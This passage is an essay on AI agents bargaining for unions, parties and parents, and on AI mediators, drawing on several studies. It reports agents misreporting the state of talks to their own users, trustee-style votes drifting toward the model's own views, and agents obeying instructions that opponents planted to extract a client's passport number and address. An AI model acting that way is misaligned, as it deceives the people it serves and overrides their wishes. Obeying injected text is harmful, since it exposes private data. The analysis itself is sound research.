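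A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it bargains. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, with 120 games per model in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents both as buyer and as seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks, but the mini model bargained much worse. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that people choosing an AI agent can't judge its bargaining skill from a general test.

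### How much an agent knows about its own side

To bargain well for someone, an agent needs to know what they want. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents learned this. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like more. They also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well each agent understood their taste. The agents put pairs of these books in the same order as the people they represented 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

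Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly. When the researchers reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

An accuracy of 61% would not be good enough for groups A and B. Suppose each side's agent has a 61% chance of correctly identifying which issue its side cares about more, and the agents are otherwise perfect. If both are right, they make the good swap. If only one is right, both agents bargain for the same issue, and we can assume they settle for an even split. If both are wrong, they make the reverse swap, which leaves A with 20 points and B with 30. On average, A gains 6.6 points over the even split and B gains 4.4, which together are 22% of the 50 points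 available. At 90% accuracy, they would gain 80% of those points. Better interviews could therefore help these groups more than better bargaining. A political group's priorities may also be easier to identify than a reader's taste in novels, because the group publishes manifestos and has a voting record.

### Stated wishes and long-term interests

An agent that knows what its side wants may still have to decide whether to pursue it. Political theorists have long debated this question about elected representatives. They call a representative who does what constituents ask a "delegate", and one who does what he or she judges to be best for them a "trustee". Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. An AI system that negotiates for one party could act as either a delegate or a trustee.

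Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two by having language models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. In the first condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the second, it acted as a trustee. One version of the trustee estimated how well off the person would be, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods if they voted yes and if they voted no. It then chose the vote with the higher total

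*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a yes vote is worth 30 in the first period and 60 in each later one, and a no vote is worth 60 at first and 50 afterwards. With α at 1, yes wins by 330 to 310. With α at 0.5, no wins by about 108 to 88.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without any voter in mind. On contested questions such as immigration, votes cast with heavy weight on the long term were closer to the model's own view:

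| Model | Predicted votes that matched the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was most pronounced for Republican and low-income voters.

Fulay and colleagues defend the trustee by pointing to five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, where the trustee votes moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's own view already matched the experts' on these topics, so the same drift towards the model's opinion would have produced this result. A fairer test would use questions on which the experts and the model disagree. Because the people were fictional,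 the researchers also couldn't check whether any vote served a person's long-term interests.

In a negotiation, a trustee could give away what its side came to defend. If A's agent decides that A's members would be better off in the long run if they lost on X, it has no reason to ask for anything in return for conceding it. If the same model represents B, the two agents may quickly agree on a settlement that reflects the model's opinions and that neither group would have signed. An agent for a political group should therefore bargain for the group's stated priorities and raise any doubts about them with the group in private.

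### Agents that answer to a user

Consulting the group also has problems. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In the basic version, each agent received a full description of what its user wanted. In the other version, one side's agent had to learn this by talking to its user, who was played by another language model. The agent could ask questions during the negotiation and needed the user's consent before closing a deal.

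Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gains were largest, at 36% and 26%, in two games about dividing money, where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. Having a user present made no significant difference in the two games closest to a trade across issues, where agents divide several kinds of item that each side values differently.

It also made agents more rigid. They presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17.4% of games, compared with 2.9% without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. This barely affected earnings in the experiment, but it could prevent a trade across issues. If A's agent insists that Y is non-negotiable when A would happily give it up for X, the two sides never discuss that swap.

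In 14.3% of games, the agent also misled or wrongly pressured its own user. Most often it misreported the state of the talks, for example by claiming that a seller refused to lower the price when the seller had not said so. The rate ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. It still averaged 8.6% when the user only replied with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents that behaved this way earned neither more nor less than others, so a group couldn't detect the problem from its results.

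*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether AI agents meet duties similar to those human agents legally owe the people they act for. Its 1,764 scenarios are mostly everyday disputes over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits. The agent may accept a good offer on its own, must ask before accepting a middling one, and must never go below a set limit. It must also keep that limit and certain personal facts secret. An agent succeeds if it gets the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching its duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

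A simple program written for the test succeeded 92% of the time, while the 17 language models succeeded between 6% and 75% of the time. The models all had openly available weights, and most were small. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Even the best model had a breach rate of 18%.

The models were much better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. In one dispute, a broadband company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and she got $145. Liu measured the effect of such remarks by having the simple program reveal the limit in one added sentence. The program's share of the possible surplus fell from 70% to zero, because the scripted opponent always exploits a revealed limit. This is a worst case, since today's AI opponents often fail to exploit one.

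Opponents could also plant instructions in their messages. One opponent claimed that a compliance check required the client's passport number and address, and the agent supplied both. Across the models, agents obeyed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the cases where they received one. A political group could lose far more than a customer this way, because its agent would know which demands the group was ready to drop. The strongest current models would probably do better, but Liu didn't test them.

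### Bargaining for a group that disagrees

Each of these agents worked for one person with one set of wishes, but a union or a party has to decide whose wishes its agent should follow.

Suppose A is a union with 100 members, B is their employer, X is the union's pay demand and Y is its demand for limits on night work. The union's 75 day workers put all their points on pay. Its 25 night workers put 20 on pay and 80 on the limits. The average is 80 points on pay and 20 on the limits, as in the original example. The employer still puts 30 on pay and 70 on the limits.

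| Settlement | Each day worker | Each night worker | Union average | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split down the middle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Full pay demand, no limits on night work | 100 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| 51% of the pay demand, no limits on night work | 51 | 10.2 | 40.8 | 84.7 |
| Full pay demand, no limits, but day workers take some night shifts | 90 | 50 | 80 | 70 |

An agent that bargains for the average member makes the simple swap shown in the second row. The union's average rises by 30 points, but each night worker loses 30. The night workers are much like group C, which lost from a trade it had no part in, except that the union signed this deal on their behalf.

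An agent that bargains for the majority could do much worse. Day workers don't care about night work, so the agent has no reason to demand more than a slightly better pay rise for dropping the limits. It would accept the third settlement, and the day workers would approve it by 75 votes to 25, because it gives them 51 points instead of 50. But the union's average would fall to 40.8. An employer who knew the agent followed the majority could aim for this deal.

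No settlement covering only pay and night limits would leave the employer, the day workers and the night workers all better off than the even split, even if the pay rise were shared out differently. To get back to 50 points from pay alone, each night worker would need two and a half times the rise the union demanded. That would leave the day workers with half the rise demanded for them, no more than the even split gave them.

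Adding an issue to the talks inside the union can solve the problem. In the last row, day workers take over some night shifts, so each day worker loses 10 points and each night worker gains 30. Nobody is worse off than under the even split, and the employer gets the same deal as before. An agent that knew only the union's average weights could not have suggested this, because the averages don't show that the members disagree. The agent would need to know what each group of members wants and treat the talks inside the union as part of its job.

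AI could make it cheap to interview every member. If an agent's mistakes about individuals are random, they largely cancel out over thousands of members, but mistakes shared across many members don't. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, the gap between trustee votes and predicted votes was largest for Republicans and people on low incomes, so an agent that judged members' interests in this way might misrepresent an entire wing of a party. Members would also have a reason to exaggerate, as groups do with a mediator. A night worker could claim to care only about night work to pull the average that way.

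An average can't represent a group whose members disagree about whether an issue can be traded at all. The settlers whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed were split almost evenly on this. An agent for them would need a rule about how many members must object to put an issue off limits. If one member is enough, the agent will have almost nothing to trade, but if it takes a majority, the agent may trade away what nearly half the group considers sacred. A better model can't settle which rule to use, because that is a question about how the group governs itself.

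### Equal access, disclosure and ratification votes

The most obvious remedy for unequal agents is to give everyone the same model. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that an economy of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. But an auction would favour rich groups unless every group began with the same budget. Equal access to models would have removed the price gap between Opus and Haiku users in Project Deal, so it deserves support when a company bargains with a tenants' group.

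Giving both sides the same model wouldn't make the results equal. When Ríos and colleagues had a model bargain against a copy of itself, the seller did better if the gap between the two sides' limits was small, and the buyer did better if it was large. An employer that can easily wait out a strike also keeps that advantage whatever model the union uses. Using one model on both sides adds a further risk, since any trick that works on one agent will work on the other. Being able to pay for an agent to think longer may matter less than expected. In the conference version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, longer thinking did not reliably bring better results.

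Disclosure helps only if it reaches the right people. Telling a union that the employer's agent runs on a stronger model is useful if the union can get a better one or bring in a human negotiator. Publishing the worst terms the union would accept would let the employer take most of the gain. The union's own officials should be able to read the full record of the talks, since their agent's summary may be wrong. They could also have the negotiation replayed with a different model, as Anthropic did with its markets, though this would require the employer's cooperation or a good simulation of its agent. If the other model consistently did better, the union would have evidence of a loss that its members couldn't have noticed.

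A ratification vote lets members reject a deal before it binds them. People often reject or change what an AI proposes, but how well they vote depends on what they know about the deal, so here too members should see its text and not just the agent's account of it. A simple majority would approve both settlements that hurt the night workers. If approval needed more than 75% of the votes, the night workers could block those settlements and insist on the shared shifts. They could also hold out for most of the day workers' gain, which is the usual drawback of a veto.

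Members can't vote on every small deal if agents make thousands of them. They could instead vote on a mandate like the one in Liu's test, which says what the agent may accept alone, what it must bring back to them and what it must refuse. It would be unwise to rely on the model alone to follow the mandate. When Liu changed the limit partway through a negotiation, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. Separate software that blocked unauthorised commitments prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements by the one model tested with it. Preventing the agent from revealing secrets would also require a filter on its messages, because this software did not stop that.

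A vote can also strengthen the union's bargaining position. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents often claimed that a flexible demand was fixed, and an employer may learn to ignore such claims. But if the rules require more than 75% approval, the union's agent can truthfully say that a deal with nothing for the night workers will fail, and the employer can check the rules.

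## AI as a mediator between groups

The union's agent can't expect an honest answer if it asks the employer which demand would be easiest to grant. A mediator that serves both sides is more likely to get one, because it can talk to each in private. It can then compare many packages and put forward a draft that neither side had to propose. Either side may still lie to the mediator to get a better deal.

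### Working from one draft

Negotiators usually exchange proposals, and each side defends its own. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, devised an alternative called the single-text procedure. The mediator writes the only draft, and both sides say what is wrong with it without committing to anything. The mediator revises the draft until they can't improve it further, and only then asks each side to accept or reject it.

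President Jimmy Carter used this method at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Israel and Egypt, according to Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*. One of the Americans involved in the failed Israeli-Palestinian summit of 2000 recalls in a Carnegie Endowment article (2020) that Carter kept control of a text that went through more than twenty drafts, whereas in 2000 "our summit ran us". But there may have been no deal in 2000 that both sides could accept, in which case no drafting procedure could have produced an agreement.

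Suppose religious and secular parents disagree about four issues at their children's school. Without a deal, the school will split every issue down the middle, so each side's fallback is 50 points. Each side privately tells the mediator its priorities:

| Issue | Religious parents | Secular parents |
|---|---|---|
| Closing on religious holidays | 40 | 15 |
| School meals | 25 | 10 |
| Sex education | 20 | 45 |
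| Assemblies | 15 | 30 |

There are 16 ways to give each issue entirely to one side or the other, and only two of them are better for both sides than the even split. In the better of the two, the religious parents get their way on holidays and meals, and the secular parents on sex education and assemblies. This gives them 65 and 75 points respectively, so the mediator makes it the first draft.

The religious parents object to losing on sex education. When the mediator asks why, they explain that half of their 20 points depend on seeing the teaching materials in advance, so that they can talk to their children first. The mediator asks the secular parents about several possible changes and learns that sharing the materials in advance would lower their score by only 3 points. Both sides accept a second draft that includes this change and gives the religious parents 75 points and the secular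 parents 72.

A delegate for the religious parents would have found this harder to suggest, because asking to see the materials would have hinted that the parents could accept the lessons. The mediator could present the suggestion as its own.

With 20 issues instead of four, there would be more than a million packages. A computer could still score them all quickly if the points simply added up, but the value of one clause often depends on the others. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) describes a computer mediator for such cases. It uses simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre contract. The simplest version rewards stubbornness, since a party that refuses every change that hurts it gains from an opponent that accepts some. If both refuse, they end up with a worse contract.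 Klein and colleagues addressed this with a mediator that keeps the two sides' concessions in balance, and it found contracts close to the best possible total.

### Agreeing on words

The school's mediator could instead have written, "We want a school where every child feels respected." Both groups would probably sign this, but it wouldn't settle whether the school should close on religious holidays. Shared wording can reduce hostility and clarify what people disagree about, but groups can trade without it.

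The best-known experiment on AI mediation is about finding wording that a group can share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. In a series of studies, 5,734 people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five.

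Participants never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and a language model drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose a winner by counting the predicted rankings as votes. It repeated this to produce several statements, and the participants ranked these. They then criticised their group's favourite, again in private, and the system wrote new versions. This is much like Fisher's procedure, except that a computer writes the drafts.

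To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers asked one member of each of 75 groups to write statements too, and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had instructions but were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise drafts after criticism. So the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

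Criticism improved the drafts. In three other sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, revised statements did better when the system had been given the critiques than when it hadn't, so people weren't just favouring whatever they read last.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person switching to the larger side in one of every five groups. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

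Minority opinions had more than proportional weight in the revised statements, but minorities tended to lose supporters. The minority made up 29% of the average divided group. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in only 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The Habermas Machine couldn't propose a trade involving Brexit because it handled each question separately. Participants rated how important each question was to them, but the system didn't use those ratings. Participants also had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement, since no law or budget depended on their endorsement.

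### Could the same method find trades?

The system could rank packages of decisions instead of statements, but it would need a different way to choose the winner. Suppose the school has 60 religious parents and 40 secular ones. All 60 religious parents would rank the package that gives their group everything above all the others. That package would win, because the Habermas Machine's voting rule always picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. To find a trade, the system would first have to discard every package that leaves either group worse off than it would be without a deal.

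The follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), presents common ground as a possible first step towards negotiation. A group statement could set out what people agree on and leave the remaining disputes to a vote or to bargaining. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that AI could help parties or countries negotiate the text of a law or treaty, while they still use existing methods to settle the most important details.

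It also explains that the system counts rankings and ignores how strongly people feel because people could otherwise sway the result by exaggerating. But to find a trade, a mediator needs to know which issues matter most to each group. Asking people to rank whole packages would partly solve this. If the religious parents rank a package that gives them holidays above one that gives them sex education, they reveal that the holidays matter more to them.

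*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be designed to produce consensus. This objection has less force against trades, which leave the disagreement intact.

Participants also still have to spend time reading drafts, writing comments and coming back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would again have to trust an agent to represent them faithfully.

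### Simulated politicians

Some studies come closer to political bargaining but use no human negotiators. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They trained a language model on the manifestos of the three parties that went on to govern: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Another agent played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, and drafted agreements in 22 policy areas.

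The researchers ran the simulation three times. A different language model then traced each item in the final agreements to its source and compared it with the real coalition agreement.

| Source of the item | Share of items | At least partly in the real agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One party's demand, intact | 44% | 53% |
| One party's demand, weakened | 14% | 47% |
| Several demands combined | 14% | 59% |
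| An opening statement, but no manifesto | 7% | 41% |
| Invented during the talks | 22% | 25% |

Overall, 46% of the items appeared at least partly in the real agreement, but only 10% appeared in full. Demands taken directly from a manifesto matched more often than the average item, so copying the manifestos might have predicted the agreement just as well. The researchers didn't test this, and no human experts checked the language model's classifications.

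Van Mulders and colleagues call the combined items logrolling, but a clause that blends two parties' demands on schools is closer to a compromise. In a trade across issues, one party would get its way on schools and another on taxes, and both items would count as intact demands. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often the agents traded.

Real parties would also have to check such a draft carefully. More than a quarter of the items had no basis in any manifesto, including a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education.

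A party's leaders must also win over their own members, and AI could help draft a position that more of them accept. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using AI agents based on the records of 138 Swiss lawmakers. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, a mediator wrote "bridging statements" for each party and revised them over five rounds in response to the agents' criticism. The agents then judged whether these statements represented more of the party's factions than its official press release did.

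The bridging statements did better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist Die Mitte, but on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The mediator had an advantage in this comparison because it could revise its text to satisfy the same agents that scored it, while the press office had no such feedback. No lawmakers rated the texts, and the agents' ratings of press releases agreed better with ratings based on lawmakers' own speeches for the Social Democrats (correlation 0.68) than for the People's Party (0.22). Gudiño-Rosero warns that a bridging statement can hide disagreements that voters need to know about.

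Mediation can also begin before the talks, when the parties choose their AI agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* in which two bargainers end up with cheap models, and one also adds a tool that improves its bargaining position. Both would do better if they used stronger models and neither used the tool, but each gains by deviating from that arrangement.

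They then used data on how 13 language models bargained with each other. If each side chose the model that served it best, given the other's choice, their total payoff was about 0.073 on the study's scale. A mediator that recommended pairs of models, and offered both sides vouchers for following its advice, could raise the total by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the full cost of the vouchers. But these figures were calculated from past games. The models took turns making offers in a simple bargaining game, so the gains probably came from quicker and more frequent agreements, not from better trades.

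### Which deal would a neutral mediator choose?

Even a mediator with no stake in the outcome has to choose between efficient deals. In the school example, suppose there are twice as many religious parents as secular ones, and the parents can share control of an issue:

| What the mediator aims for | Change to the second draft | Religious parents | Secular parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | None | 75 | 72 |
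| Equal gains | Secular parents control about a twelfth of the meals | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Gains in proportion to numbers | Religious parents control about a quarter of the assemblies | 78.8 | 64.4 |

None of these deals can be improved for both sides at once. The choice between them depends on what people think is fair, and improving the model won't resolve that. The parties should agree on the aim before they know which version would suit them best, because afterwards each will have a reason to argue for the version that favours it.

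A mediator can also favour one side without anyone intending it. In early tests, Van Mulders and colleagues found that an ordinary language model acting as formateur favoured moderate parties. They replaced it with the model trained on the manifesto of the largest party, the N-VA, told it to act as a neutral broker and gave it figures for each party's voting power. The N-VA got 40% of the measured influence, though it held half of the coalition's seats. Using the largest party's model may be sensible for forecasting real coalition talks, which the largest party usually leads, but a small party would have good reason to reject a mediator based on its biggest rival.

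The mediator's wording can also favor one side. Describing the dispute over sex education as one about parents' rights puts the secular parents at a disadvantage from the start, while describing it as one about children's right to information does the same to the religious parents. In the UK study, the Habermas Machine's leanings didn't significantly predict which way people's opinions moved, but the test covered only nine questions and could have missed a modest bias.

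A platform that sells its own models has a more obvious conflict of interest. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's calculations, a platform raised the total payoff by about 11% by allowing only Google's Gemini models. That restriction also sends all the business to one company, so a platform that sells models could present its commercial interest as help for the parties. But unless the platform also banned one outdated Gemini model, both sides could end up choosing it and do worse than if all models were allowed.

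### Can the parties check the mediator?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample "system card" for the Habermas Machine. The card describes what the system does and where it needs human oversight. According to the card, for example, the machine doesn't inform participants about the issue. A card like this helps groups decide whether to use a mediator, but it can't show whether the mediator treated them fairly.

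Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the system's predictions of their preferences so they can correct any errors. The school's parents could also run the same case many times with the two groups' names swapped. If the religious parents, with the same priorities, did better under their own name than under the other group's, the mediator would be biased.

Confidentiality limits these checks. Each side can correct the mediator's information about itself, but can't see what the other side said. An auditor both sides trust could read everything and rerun the negotiation. The auditor should also look for attempts to manipulate the mediator, since Gudiño-Rosero found that people could often skew an AI-written consensus by planting instructions in their opinions.

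### Effects on people outside the talks

In principle, a mediator could count effects on absent people. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating affected outsiders as additional players when designing a mediator. Suppose closing the school on religious holidays costs other families 20 points because they have to arrange childcare. The school could instead stay open and let religious pupils take those days off. The religious parents would get 65 points instead of 75, the secular parents would still get 72, and the other families would lose nothing.

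A mediator that serves only the two groups will choose to close the school, which gives them a total of 147 points instead of 137. One that gives the other families equal weight will keep the school open, because their loss brings the total for closure down to 127.

The religious parents would lose 10 points by accepting the second mediator, so they would prefer the first. If negotiating parties can choose their mediator freely, mediators that protect outsiders will tend to lose business.

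The religious parents might still accept the more careful mediator if outsiders could block the deal. Suppose the school board would certainly approve keeping the school open but might reject closing it, and a rejection would return both groups to 50 points. If the chance of rejection is *p*, the closure is worth an average of 75 − 25*p* points to the religious parents, so they should prefer the more careful mediator if *p* is above 40%. The secular parents should prefer it if there is any risk of rejection, since they get 72 points from whichever deal goes through.

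Finding out what outsiders could lose is harder. AI could simulate the views of people who can't speak for themselves, but Gudiño-Rosero's agents often represented the People's Party poorly even with up to 20 years of legislative records. The negotiating groups might also tell the mediator less if they thought it could use the information against them.

A more modest rule would let the mediator look for the best deal for the two groups but require it to list who else the deal would affect, and how. The religious parents could still ask for the closure, but the other families would have a chance to object before the board voted.
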